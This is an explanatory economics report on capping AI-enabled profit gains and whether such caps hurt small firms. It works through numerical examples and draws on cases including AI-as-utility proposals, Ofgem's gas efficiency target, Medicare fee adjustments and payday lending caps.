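# Price regulation of AI-driven profits and its effect on small firms

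## AI profits, price rules and why firm size matters

Price regulation legally limits what firms may charge or how much profit they may make. Governments have used it mostly for water, electricity, telephone service, rent and medicines, where buyers have few sellers to choose from. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question of using it more widely, because AI can cut a firm's costs faster than its prices fall, and the firm keeps the difference. A cap on prices or profit margins would give customers some or all of that difference. Critics object that such a cap would hurt small firms more than large ones and strengthen incumbents, the large firms already established in a market.

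Suppose a bookkeeping firm charges $100 to prepare a set of accounts, at a cost of $90. It gives most of the data entry to an AI system, and its cost falls to $70. If the price stays at $100, profit per job rises from $10 to $30. The extra $20 is an AI-enabled profit gain, meaning extra profit that a firm keeps because AI lowered its costs, or raised demand for its product, while its prices fell by less. If the firm instead drops its price to $85, customers get $15 of the $20 saving and the firm's gain shrinks to $5. Economists call the share of a cost change that reaches customers through prices the pass-through, which is 75% here.

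### Why the gain may or may not last

Competition tends to remove the gain once rivals have the same tool. A firm still charging $100 loses customers to one charging $95, which loses them to one charging $90. The price settles near $80 if a bookkeeper needs about $10 a job above costs to stay in business.

Rivals may be slow to cut their costs, though. While those costs stay at $90, they cannot charge much less than $100, so the firm with AI can charge $99, take some of their business and keep nearly all of the saving. That gain ends when the rivals catch up.

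A gain that rests on market power, the ability to hold price above cost without losing most customers, has no such end date. The textbook case is a monopolist with straight-line demand. If it sells a − bP units at price P, and each unit costs c, its profit is (P − c)(a − bP), which is largest at P = a/(2b) + c/2. The price therefore changes by half of any change in c, so a saving of $20 per unit lowers the price by $10 and the monopolist keeps the other $10. The share passed on differs with other shapes of demand, and with some of them a monopolist lowers its price by more than the saving.

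The mechanics of price-setting also matter. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) simulates algorithmic pricing and separates how often sellers can change their prices from how quickly they see their rivals' prices. In one treatment, prices fell by less than costs. The simulation covers only one size of cost cut, so it is evidence that incomplete pass-through can happen but doesn't show how common it is.

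Evidence on actual prices is mixed. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, finds that industries that use AI more intensively charge lower prices, partly because they spend less on labour and materials. But some software prices have risen. Goldman Sachs, cited in Fortune (2026), pointed to increases of 50% for Adobe's photography plan and 45% for Intuit's QuickBooks, both of which have new AI features. Official statistics do not adjust for those features, so part of the increase may reflect a better product. Even so, small firms are paying more for QuickBooks, which is accounting software for small businesses.

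### Who is gaining so far

Profit gains from AI could go to companies that sell it, companies with market power that use it, or companies that use it in competitive markets. AI sellers have the most striking sales figures, but revenue is a poor guide to their profit.

The clearest winner is the chipmaker Nvidia, whose processors run most large AI systems. It had revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is 56 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. Two developers that buy such computing power made operating losses. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in its third quarter, mainly because of expensive short-term computing contracts, according to Nolan (2026) in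 *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, which draws on the company's stock-market filing. Excluding stock-based pay and a $2 billion charge for an employee donation programme, its margin was 15%, down from 19% a quarter earlier. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion over the same months, while its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

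Both developers are also competing by cutting prices, at least for now. Price reductions and discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery partly to aggressive price cuts.

This may change. *Artificial intelligence* (Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin, 2026), a literature review for the New Zealand government, describes strong tendencies toward concentration among AI developers, which have led some economists to propose regulating dominant developers, including their prices. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), a monopolist sets the price of AI equal to the wage of the labour it replaces. The bookkeeper's cost would then return to $90, and the AI company would keep the whole $20. The model in *The Economics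 of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) has a milder result. Cheaper computing always raises the AI provider's profit and always benefits consumers, but it can lower the profit of the firms in between when the computing needed to adapt a model to their business is expensive to begin with. A regulator who caps the price of the bookkeeper's work could therefore be targeting profit that has already gone to the AI company.

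There is less evidence on the users, and most studies group firms by size rather than market power. Size is an imperfect guide to market power. A large supermarket may have thin margins, while the only pharmacy in a small town may have considerable power over its prices.

With that caveat, some large users do seem to be ahead. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used annual reports for 2016 to 2025 to grade 510 of the largest listed US companies on a five-point scale of AI adoption. Among technology firms, the average net profit margin was 14.4% at the lowest grade, 12.4% at the middle one and 17.4% at the top, a dip and recovery that they call a J-curve. They rightly make no causal claim, because profitable firms can better afford deep adoption and because adoption took off only in 2023, so the top grades come disproportionately from recent years. Outside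 the technology sector, just 19 firms had reached the top grade, too few for a comparison. Adams, Liu and Miller (2026), in *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*, used job advertisements to identify firms that set prices with AI. They found that these firms were larger and more productive to start with, and conclude that the technology then made them grow faster and become more profitable.

Evidence from banks points in the opposite direction. In a study of 809 US financial institutions, *The Innovation Tax* (2026) finds that banks adopting generative AI were strong performers beforehand, but that adoption itself cut their return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) by 4.28 percentage points as they absorbed the cost of integration. Higher sales also need not mean higher profit. In field experiments at a large online retail platform, reported in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*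 (2025), the effect on sales ranged from undetectable to a 16.3% increase, depending on where in the business the platform used AI, but the experiments did not measure the profit on those sales.

Ordinary firms in competitive markets may have little AI-driven profit to cap yet. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 US finance executives. Their answers imply that AI will raise labour productivity in 2026 by 1.62% at firms with fewer than 500 workers and by 2.41% at larger ones. Few reported or expected much change in costs; the gains came mainly from new products and from reaching more customers. Medical device makers show a similar split between productivity and profit. In *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026), each additional AI device is associated with about 2.9% higher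 labour productivity at small firms, but the link to profit margins disappears under a second estimation method.

### Size and scale economies

Survey estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* gives 78% for the United States, based on a survey of executives, while the Census Bureau figure that Yu and colleagues cite for spring 2026 is 19.8%, which covers use in the previous two weeks. In both surveys, larger firms use AI more, and the Census rate was 35.3% among firms with at least 250 employees. OpenAI's customer records show the same pattern. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that US public companies with ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product, were larger and more valuable than those without it, although some of the others may buy AI elsewhere.

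One reason is economies of scale. Average cost per unit falls as output grows, usually because a firm spreads fixed costs over more units. Suppose installing and checking the bookkeeper's AI system costs $50,000 a year whatever the volume of work. That is 50 cents a job for a firm with 100,000 jobs a year, but $50 a job for a firm with 1,000. The system saves $20 a job, so the small firm does better without it.

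How far AI works like this is disputed. Most firms rent it. Baslandze and colleagues found that subscriptions, services and training make up 65% of AI spending at small firms, and that the median small firm plans to spend $357 per worker in 2026, compared with $258 at large firms. That disadvantage is far smaller than the fifty dollars against fifty cents in the example. Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a policy brief sceptical of new regulation, argue that AI lowers the smallest size at which a business can survive, because it does work that once required extra staff or cofounders. Much depends on how AI companies charge. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a monopolist that charges a fee that rises with use and a fixed access fee. The access fee keeps some firms out of the market, as the $50,000 does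 in the example. Capping only one of the fees leads the monopolist to collect more through the other.

### What the main price rules do with a saving

Regulators developed these rules for utilities and similar industries, so the rules' effect on AI savings is inferred from how they work in those industries.

A price cap is a legal maximum on what a firm may charge. Many caps move each year by a formula:

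allowed price change = inflation minus X

X is a percentage that the regulator chooses, usually by estimating how much faster the industry can cut its costs than the rest of the economy. Britain applied the formula to British Telecom when it privatised the company in 1984, with X at 3. If inflation is 3% and X is 2%, the bookkeeper's $100 limit rises to $101. The limit does not change with the firm's own costs, so a firm whose cost drops to $70 keeps the entire saving until the regulator next reviews the cap, commonly after four or five years. Customers get the saving from then on. Regulators delay the review to give the firm a reason to look for savings. A cap has an effect only if it is binding, meaning below the price the firm would otherwise charge. If competition has already brought the price down to $80, a limit of $101 changes nothing.

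Under rate-of-return regulation, the regulator sets a price that covers the firm's allowed costs plus a permitted return on its capital, say $90 plus $10. If AI cuts the cost to $70, the next review lowers the price to $80. The firm keeps the saving only until then, so if reviews are frequent it has little reason to adopt AI. The rule also favours buying equipment over the rented AI that most firms now use, because the firm earns a return on capital it owns but not on running costs such as an AI subscription.

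A margin cap limits profit, or the mark-up, as a share of revenue or cost. Suppose the cap is 10% of revenue and the bookkeeper just meets it, charging $100 for a job that costs $90. If the cost falls to $70, the highest legal price is $70 divided by 0.9, or $77.78, which leaves a profit of $7.78. For as long as the rule lasts, customers receive more than the whole $20 saving, and the firm earns $2.22 less per job than before. It would need about 29% more jobs to earn the same total profit. A firm that expects this may decide not to cut its costs.

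An efficiency target is a yearly cost saving that the regulator assumes and deducts in advance from what a firm may charge or recover. It is often part of another rule, for instance as a component of X. Leaving inflation aside, a target of 2% a year lowers an allowed cost of $90 to $81.35 after five years. Customers get that reduction whether or not the firm achieves the saving. A bookkeeper whose cost has dropped to $70 keeps the $11.35 difference until the next review, while one whose cost is still $90 is $8.65 short on every job.

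### The claim in three parts

The objection to capping AI-enabled profit gains combines three statements that need separate tests. The first is that a binding cap takes more from small firms than from large ones, in proportion to their sales. The second is that some small firms leave the market as a result, or never enter it. The third is that incumbents end up with more market power than they would have had without the cap. (Taxes on the profits, or public stakes in the firms that earn them, leave prices alone and raise different questions.)

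A small firm may lose more than its large rival under a price cap without going out of business. It may still cover its costs, its owner may accept a lower income, or it may drop the capped service and keep the others. When small firms do exit, that alone does not give incumbents market power. Their share of sales goes up, but prices stay close to cost if several of them remain and compete, or if new firms can enter as cheaply as Fruits and Stout expect. A cap that still binds also prevents incumbents from using any new power to raise the capped price. They could use it only by worsening service, raising prices on products outside the cap, or raising prices after the cap ends.

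Small firms would lose ground in some markets even without regulation, because larger rivals adopt AI sooner and undercut them. The number of small firms that closed under a price cap therefore proves little unless it is compared with the number that closed in similar markets without one.

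## Where AI savings already meet regulated prices

Law professors have proposed regulating AI companies as utilities, which could include setting their prices. Britain's energy regulator and the US Medicare programme already set prices in industries that might use AI, and both deduct expected efficiency savings from those prices in advance.

### Regulating AI developers as utilities

A cap on the price of AI lowers costs for small firms that rent it. If an AI system saves a bookkeeper $20 on each job and the AI company charges $15 for it, the bookkeeper is left with $5. If a regulator caps the charge at $5, the bookkeeper has $15 to keep or pass on to customers. The main objections to utility pricing are therefore that developers might stop paying to train new models and that smaller developers might not survive on a price set with larger ones in mind.

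*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A few firms dominate chipmaking, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing. Models are expensive to train. The application layer, which includes ChatGPT, looks more crowded, but its companies depend on the concentrated layers beneath it.

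The paper also raises concerns other than high prices about those lower layers. A company that sells both a model and applications built on it can favour its own products, copy a customer's idea or make it costly to switch suppliers. The paper argues for setting rules in advance rather than bringing antitrust cases after the damage. It also says the industry's structure is stable enough to regulate now, despite rapid technical change, and that waiting would give the companies time to entrench their power.

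They discuss rate regulation, the American term for controlling a utility's prices, and group it with nondiscrimination and open-access rules, which require a supplier to serve customers on similar terms. They also discuss structural separation, which bars a company from operating in two layers at once, and interoperability rules, which make products from different suppliers work together. Outside utility law, they consider industrial policy and public options, meaning government-backed services that compete with private ones. A shorter brief based on the same research, published by Vanderbilt University (2023), lists separation, nondiscrimination and interoperability as utility tools for AI.

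Sitaraman returned to the subject in October 2026, after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had begun comparing intelligence to electricity and water. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) explains that American law has applied utility principles to railways, banks, grain elevators and even blacksmiths who shod horses. Lawmakers had no checklist, but these businesses usually sold a service that other activities needed, and something limited competition among them, such as economies of scale, the cost of switching suppliers or network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it. Because utility regulation never followed a single blueprint, Sitaraman treats the choice of which AI layers to regulate as separate from the choice of tools for each.

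Two of the traditional goals Sitaraman lists have opposite implications for small firms. One is to stop a utility from overcharging the businesses that depend on it, which makes those businesses more willing to invest. The other is to prevent "destructive competition". Regulators have often tried to do this by limiting entry as well as prices, and limits on entry protect incumbents. He acknowledges that some people attribute the whole field to regulatory capture, because regulated businesses can benefit from the rules.

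Recent proposals in Washington focus more on the industry's structure. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which Sitaraman directs, suggests in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* that Congress consider a "Glass-Steagall for AI" and utility-style regulation if the investment boom ends in a crash. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from securities dealing. In December 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Seattle Democrat, proposed a similar split between AI infrastructure and AI systems, along with federal charters and safety testing (Saxena 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). Separation would affect prices only indirectly, by removing a supplier's reason to overcharge firms that compete with its own products.

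### Is AI a natural monopoly?

The usual justification for setting a utility's price is that the business is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. Economists write the condition as

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

where Q is the total quantity, Q1 and Q2 are the amounts that two firms would each supply, and C is the cost of producing a given amount. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and 10 cents a job to run, and customers want 5 billion jobs. One company can do them all for $1.5 billion, or 30 cents a job. Two companies that each train a model and do half the jobs spend $2.5 billion between them, or 50 cents a job.

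In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply that training costs are a much smaller barrier than this suggests. Training the world's best model is very expensive, but matching it six months later is cheap. Each further gain in ability takes disproportionately more computing, and better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level. Their main example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose V3 model caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They point out that this happened after Narechania and Sitaraman wrote.

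They also reject the comparison with social networks. Until late 2024, developers improved their models mostly by training them on more human-produced data, so a company with more users could collect more data, build a better model and attract still more users. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems in virtual environments and learns from the answers that prove correct, so progress depends more on how good those environments are than on how many users the company has.

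Suppose the second company in the example can train its model for $100 million. Doing half the jobs would then cost it $350 million, including training, or 14 cents each. A single supplier could do all the jobs for $1.5 billion, compared with $1.6 billion for the two companies, so the market still meets the textbook definition of a natural monopoly. But competition from the second company stops the leader from charging much more than 14 cents. At that price, the leader earns 4 cents above running cost on each of its 2.5 billion jobs, or $100 million. Its training cost $1 billion, so it has to recover the other $900 million before the second company enters the market.

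A price cap could prevent that. If customers buy half the jobs before the follower arrives, a cap of 30 cents would let this leader recover only $500 million of its training bill by then, though the same cap would be enough to cover all of a lasting monopolist's costs. Drawing on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's Nobel-winning work on innovation and growth, Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power can pay for innovation, much as a patent does, so limiting it could raise prices and lower quality in the long run. They consider utility-style control of prices and quality especially harmful, and suggest that even if AI companies did gain market power, the best response may be to do nothing for now.

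Recent results for AI developers fit Goldstein and Salib's account better than Narechania and Sitaraman's. Anthropic and OpenAI both made operating losses in the third quarter of 2026 while cutting prices. One would not expect this of secure monopolists, although companies sometimes accept losses to win a market they hope to dominate later. However, Goldstein and Salib's argument covers only general-purpose models, not chips, cloud computing, or what happens when one company operates in several layers. The case for regulation looks stronger for chips, given the size of Nvidia's profits.

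A follower's model also holds down prices only for customers who can manage without the newest model. A bookkeeper entering invoices probably can, but a small software company whose competitors all use the latest model may have to pay the leader's price.

### Pricing AI near its running cost

A separate argument for cheaper AI asks what a developer should charge if it cared about society as well as profit. Leading developers say that they do, and Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, work out what this would mean for their prices. They start from the standard rule for a firm with market power:

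(P − MC) / P = 1/ε

P is the price and MC is marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. The elasticity ε measures how strongly customers respond to price. If ε is 2, a 1% price rise reduces sales by about 2%. With a marginal cost of 10 cents and an elasticity of 2, the most profitable price is 20 cents.

Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 on the right-hand side with a number M, which reflects the company's motives. A company that cares only about profit has an M of 1. Caring about the size of the whole economy moves M towards 0, where price equals marginal cost. Caring about inequality raises M if the AI competes mainly with low-paid workers and lowers it if it competes with high-paid ones. Wanting to avoid disrupting jobs raises M, possibly above 1 for a while. In the example, an M of 0.5 gives a price of about 13.3 cents.

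The paper then applies the formula to 525 US occupations, assuming an AI that can do the work in each at half the cost of labour. A company that values both profit and public welfare should price closer to marginal cost in every occupation. The efficiency gains far outweigh the effects on inequality, because the losses do not fall mainly on low-income workers. A company that cares about profit and job stability but not about wider welfare should at first charge more than the profit-maximising price. The paper also opposes taxing AI to protect workers, because a monopolist's high price already slows the spread of AI at consumers' expense.

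Their advice is for companies choosing their own prices, and it does not transfer easily to a regulator. Profit in the model is revenue minus running costs, with no training bill, so a price equal to marginal cost would never repay the $1 billion in the earlier example. The model also assumes a monopoly over the AI, which Goldstein and Salib dispute, and the firms that use the AI operate competitively and without economies of scale. It therefore supports cheaper AI in general but cannot show whether small firms would gain more from it than large ones. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

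### British gas networks and the 1% target

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, deducts expected savings from what gas networks may recover from customers. Four companies run the eight regional networks of local pipes, each with a monopoly in its area. The largest, Cadent, serves about 11 million homes and businesses, according to its *Notice of Appeal*. Ofgem sets the companies' revenue for five years at a time, and the current period, RIIO-3, runs from April 2026 to March 2031.

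Ofgem estimates what each company needs to spend, then reduces that amount by 1% a year for productivity gains that it believes even the most efficient company can make, for instance by adopting new technology. Ofgem calls this efficiency target the ongoing efficiency challenge. Companies that lag behind the best face a separate catch-up target. According to the law firm Ashurst, the 1% applies across the networks that RIIO-3 covers, which include long-distance electricity and gas transmission.

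If the target applies from the first year, a company with an allowance of £100 million a year before the deduction would lose £1 million in that year, £4.9 million in the fifth, and £14.8 million over all five years. The 0.5% that the gas companies proposed would remove about half as much.

Ofgem asked the consulting firm Grant Thornton to test whether 1% was reasonable. Grant Thornton's *Independent Report on Ongoing Efficiency* (2025) starts with past productivity growth in other industries, taken from the EU KLEMS database. These figures gave estimates from −1.0% to 4.2% a year, a range too wide to be of much use. The estimates depended on how productivity was measured, which industries were compared with energy networks, and which years were included.

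The main dispute over measurement was between gross output and value added. Gross output counts everything a firm produces. Value added subtracts the materials and services it buys from others, so the same saving is a larger percentage of it. If bought-in inputs make up half the value of a firm's output, a 1% improvement measured against gross output is roughly 2% against value added. Grant Thornton saw merit in both but chose gross output as the more cautious measure. It then took a simple average across a set of industries similar to the one used in the previous price control, plus most of the industries that interested parties had suggested. It used data going back to 1970 but left out the financial crisis and pandemic years. These choices narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 1.3%.

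The consultants then used other evidence to argue for a minimum of 0.7%, the most ambitious figure any of the network companies had proposed. They reasoned that companies know their own industry, have an incentive to propose low targets, and should all have the same opportunity to benefit from new technology. For the upper end, they judged 1% credible based on recent decisions by regulators, none above 1%, and forecasts for the whole economy. Past decisions are weak evidence of what companies can achieve, though, because regulators made those judgements under the same uncertainty.

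AI was cited as a reason to expect faster savings than in the past. Grant Thornton found very little empirical evidence of how AI would affect future efficiency, and it gave less weight to questions that were still open to argument. It identified one way AI could justify a higher target. Ofgem could give most weight to 1997–2007, when information technology was spreading, and treat that period as a guide to the effect of AI. Ofgem instead kept the 1% target from the previous price control, which began in 2021. The target therefore covers savings from any source, including AI, but it is not an estimate of what AI will save.

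The gas companies appealed to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which hears challenges to some regulators' price controls. According to GEMA's *Response to Appeals* (2026), the defence filed by Ofgem's governing authority, their 0.5% came from a consultants' report that gave a range of 0.2% to 0.8%. They argued that Ofgem had misread Britain's weak productivity growth since 2008 and was wrong to think that regulated networks were unaffected by it. They also argued that its qualitative reasons could not support a figure as high as 1%. Ofgem's own consultants gave this last objection some support, at least on AI, where they had found arguments but few measurements.

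Cadent, NGN, SGN and WWU's *Joint Reply to GEMA's Response* (2026) accused Ofgem of misstating both the companies' case and its own earlier reasoning, and of arguing in effect that its choice could not be wrong if it had followed a proper process. Ofgem held that the target had no single right answer and called for expert judgement. Citizens Advice (2026), which represents household and small-business energy customers, joined the case on Ofgem's side. It argued that productivity figures from competitive industries are probably too low for regulated networks.

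The appeal was unlikely to settle who was right about productivity, because the CMA can overturn a decision only if it is wrong on one of five legal grounds, such as an error of fact or of law, and it does not set the target afresh. The CMA provisionally found that Ofgem was not wrong on any of the points raised, in its *Summary of provisional determinations* (2026), published on 14 August. The companies could still comment on those findings before the CMA made its decision. According to its *Energy licence modification appeals 2026* (2026), the CMA made its final determinations on 29 October, a month later than first planned, and published them with an order on 5 November.

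One of the companies, SGN, which runs the networks in Scotland and the south-east of England, also objected to how Ofgem's cost model handled scale. The model uses uniform weights to combine several cost drivers into a single measure of size, the composite scale variable. SGN argued that this ignored differences between the companies' cost structures.

In a simplified example, a model measures a network's size as the average of two scores, one for length of pipe and one for number of customers. A rural network scores 120 for pipe and 80 for customers, while an urban one scores 80 and 120. Both have a size of 100, so they get the same allowance. If each point for pipe costs £1 million and each point for customers costs £0.5 million, the rural network needs £160 million and the urban one £140 million. An allowance of £150 million leaves the rural network £10 million short even if it is perfectly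 efficient.

Ofgem replied that it had considered SGN's alternative and had good reasons for preferring its own method. SGN also complained that Ofgem had replaced the company's forecasts for some pipe-replacement work with standardised ones. Ofgem said the change had increased SGN's allowance. The CMA provisionally rejected both objections.

SGN is a large company, and it did not complain that the formula favours big networks over small ones. Still, Ofgem had only a handful of companies to model and years of detailed data on each. A regulator capping the prices of thousands of bookkeepers would know far less about why their costs differ. The gas case cannot show whether an advance deduction drives out small competitors, because these networks have none.

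### Medicare's efficiency adjustment

Doctors' practices vary much more in size, from one-person offices to hospital systems that employ thousands. Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, sets a fee for each service a doctor provides. Doctors who take part can charge patients little or nothing beyond that fee, so the fee works much like a price cap. Each fee has separate components for the doctor's work, the practice's running costs and malpractice insurance.

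For 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, cut the work component of doctors' fees by 2.5% for most services that it does not price by time, including operations and scans. Ordinary office visits were exempt. CMS got the 2.5% by adding up five years of the productivity adjustment in its index of doctors' costs, reasoning that doctors become more efficient as they gain experience and as technology and workflows improve. This reasoning covers technology in general, and the figure is not an estimate of savings from AI. If work makes up half of a $100 fee, the adjustment removes $1.25, whether or not the practice has become faster.

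The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' association, opposed the adjustment and warned about its effect on private practices. The same rule also raised payments for care in doctors' offices relative to care in hospitals, by cutting what Medicare pays toward doctors' overhead when they work in a hospital. A private practice that treats most of its patients in its own office could gain overall. Independent surgeons who operate mainly in hospitals could lose from both changes, because the adjustment cuts their fees and the rule reduces their overhead payments while they still have an office to maintain.

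Earlier research suggests that such payment differences affect who owns practices. Dranove and Ody (2019), in *Employed for Higher Pay?*, studied a 2010 change to Medicare's fees that widened the gap between payments for care in hospital-owned practices and in independent ones. A hospital that bought a practice could then collect more for the same service. They estimate that the change explains about a fifth of the growth in the number of doctors employed by hospitals between 2009 and 2013.

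This supports the concern that payment rules can strengthen large organisations, but the cause was a difference in what Medicare paid large and small providers. By the same logic, the higher relative payments for office care in 2026 should weaken the incentive for hospitals to buy practices. The 2.5% adjustment applies to both large and small providers, but it could still do more damage to small practices if they have less other income to absorb it. Researchers could test this by comparing practices that mostly perform procedures with similar ones that mostly provide office visits, which the adjustment does not apply to.

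## One price cap for firms with unequal costs

A regulator usually sets one cap for a whole market, but the firms in it rarely have the same costs. Ofgem adjusted each gas network's allowance for its size. A regulator of thousands of bookkeepers would find it far simpler to publish a single figure, but the firms with the highest costs would have the most trouble operating under it.

The cost that matters is the average cost of a unit:

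average cost = cost per extra unit + fixed cost / output

Fixed costs, such as rent or a yearly software contract, add less to the cost of each unit as output grows. A firm can keep selling below its average cost for a while, provided each sale still brings in more than it costs to supply, because closing would not recover rent it has already paid. When the lease or contract comes up for renewal, the firm does better to leave the market if the cap is still below its average cost.

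### Two firms and one cap

In this invented example, two firms make the same product for $90 a unit and sell it for $100. The large firm sells 1,000,000 units a year and the small one 50,000. After both adopt AI, the large firm's average cost drops to $72 and the small firm's to $85, because the small firm spreads its AI spending over fewer units. These averages would result if each firm paid about $684,000 a year for AI, plus running costs of $71.32 a unit. The yearly AI bill would add 68 cents to the cost of each unit at the large firm and $13.68 at the small one.

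At a price of $100, the large firm now earns $28 a unit and the small one $15, up from $10 each. To give customers some of this gain, a regulator caps the price at the industry's average cost plus 10%. Together the firms spend $76.25 million to make 1.05 million units, or $72.62 each, so the cap comes to about $80. At that price the large firm earns $8 a unit, while the small firm loses $5 a unit, or $250,000 a year.

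The small firm would benefit from growing, but not from giving up AI, since its cost would then go back to $90. At $80, each sale contributes $8.68 towards the AI bill, so the firm would break even at about 79,000 units, 58% more than it sells now.

The regulator could instead raise the cap to $86, which would leave the small firm a profit of $1 a unit. Customers would pay $6 more a unit, or $6.3 million a year in total, which is more than the small firm's entire revenue of $4.3 million at that price. The large firm would receive $6 million of the increase. A subsidy of $5 a unit would cover the small firm's losses at the lower cap for $250,000, but the government would have to know how large those losses were.

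The outcome also depends on how the regulator calculates the average. The $72.62 figure weights each firm's cost by its output, so the large firm's cost counts twenty times as much as the small firm's. A simple average of $72 and $85 is $78.50, and adding 10% gives a cap of $86.35, which covers the small firm's cost. Under either method, a firm loses money if its average cost exceeds the regulator's average by more than the allowed margin. The small firm's cost is 17% above the weighted average, so it loses money with a 10% margin.

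### A cap on the large firm alone

Capping only the large firm's price may not save the small firm. Before the cap, the small firm could charge $100 because the large firm did. Once the law brings the large firm down to $80, customers who see no difference between the two products will not pay more than $80 for either. The small firm can legally charge $86, but hardly anyone will buy at that price. The large firm's high price, which produced its AI-enabled profit gain, was also keeping the small firm in business. Economists call this effect a price umbrella.

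Losing some customers also raises the small firm's average cost. If 10,000 of its 50,000 customers leave, the AI bill adds $17.11 to each remaining unit, and the firm needs a price of $88.42 to break even. Raising the price to that level drives away more customers.

The exemption helps the small firm in two cases. The large firm may lack the capacity to serve everyone, so some customers have to pay the small firm's price. Or some customers may prefer the small firm, perhaps because it is nearby or already knows their business, and will pay extra to stay with it.

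### Payday lending in Colorado

Several governments have capped prices in payday lending, a business with high fixed costs for each shop. A payday loan is a small loan that is typically due in full on the borrower's next payday, about two weeks later. Neither the lenders' profits nor the caps involved AI, so the evidence applies to AI only by analogy. It can help show whether the firms that close under a cap are those with few customers to spread their fixed costs over.

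Colorado rewrote its payday lending law in 2010. The new law gave borrowers at least six months to repay, sharply cut the total that lenders could charge and stopped them from collecting most of their fees at the start. The average annual interest rate, including fees, fell from 319% to 115%. Pew Charitable Trusts (2014), a non-profit that urged other states to learn from the reform, compared 2009 with 2013 in *Trial, Error, and Success in Colorado's Payday Lending Reforms*.

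| | 2009 | 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores | 505 | 235 | −53% |
| Borrowers per store | 554 | 1,102 | +99% |
| Borrowers | 279,570 | 259,000 | −7% |
| Total spent on loans | $95.1 million | $54.8 million | −42% |
| Loan revenue per store | $188,292 | $233,027 | +24% |

Lenders' revenue per borrower fell from about $340 a year to $212. A store that still had 554 borrowers in 2013 would have taken in roughly $117,000, compared with $188,000 before. The stores that stayed open made up the difference with higher volume, as the small firm in the example would if it reached 79,000 units. They gained some of that volume from the customers of stores that closed. Pew cautions that higher revenue per store does not necessarily mean higher profit.

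The figures fit the average-cost explanation, but the cap may not account for all the closures. Colorado's industry was already shrinking, from 661 stores in 2006 to 505 in 2009, after a milder 2007 law required lenders to offer some borrowers a repayment plan. If the number of stores had kept falling by the same percentage each year, about 350 would have remained in 2013. By this rough estimate, the 2010 reform explains fewer than half of the 270 closures. The reform also changed both the price and the length of loans, and nobody can separate the two effects with before-and-after totals.

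Pew also counted stores rather than companies, so a national chain that closes half its branches adds to the number of closures in the same way as independent lenders that go out of business. The Colorado data therefore support the claim that a cap concentrates sales in fewer, busier outlets, which is weaker than the claim that it eliminates small firms.

Other states show a similar pattern. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How State Rate Limits Affect Payday Loan Prices* (2014), states with lower limits on interest have fewer payday stores, and each store serves more customers. The 15 states that ban payday lending or interest above 36% have no payday stores. A 36% cap is below the average cost of every lender with a shop, whatever its size.

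### Britain's payday cap

Britain capped the cost of payday loans on 2 January 2015. Lenders may charge at most 0.8% of the amount borrowed per day, plus up to £15 if the borrower defaults, and total interest and fees may not exceed the original loan. Someone who borrows £100 for 30 days and repays on time pays at most £24.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lending, published a forecast with its proposals in July 2014. It modelled eight lending groups, comparing each group's overheads with what it would earn under different caps. At 0.8% a day, the FCA thought that as few as three online lenders might remain, along with perhaps one lender that had shops. It was fairly confident that the three largest would stay. At 0.4%, every lender in the model left. The FCA therefore expected many providers to leave a market that a few firms already dominated, which is the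 outcome critics of caps warn about.

The FCA considered a higher cap for lenders with shops because their costs were higher. These lenders served about 20% of borrowers, and the FCA doubted that many of those borrowers could switch to borrowing online. It decided against the higher cap because excessive charges hurt these borrowers at least as much as others, and because lenders might find ways to exploit having two caps. It did not expect having fewer online lenders to weaken competition much, since they already competed mostly on speed rather than price and the cap would stop them from raising prices.

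The Competition and Markets Authority's *Payday lending market investigation* (2014) reports that the FCA told the CMA in August 2014 that its numbers were "very cautious estimates". The model left out lenders' possible responses, such as changing their products. Many of the smaller lenders had other lines of business, such as pawnbroking, and the FCA thought they were likely to adapt. Its earlier look at other countries had suggested that larger firms did much of the adapting. In Australia and Canada, they had moved into other products, including pawnbroking.

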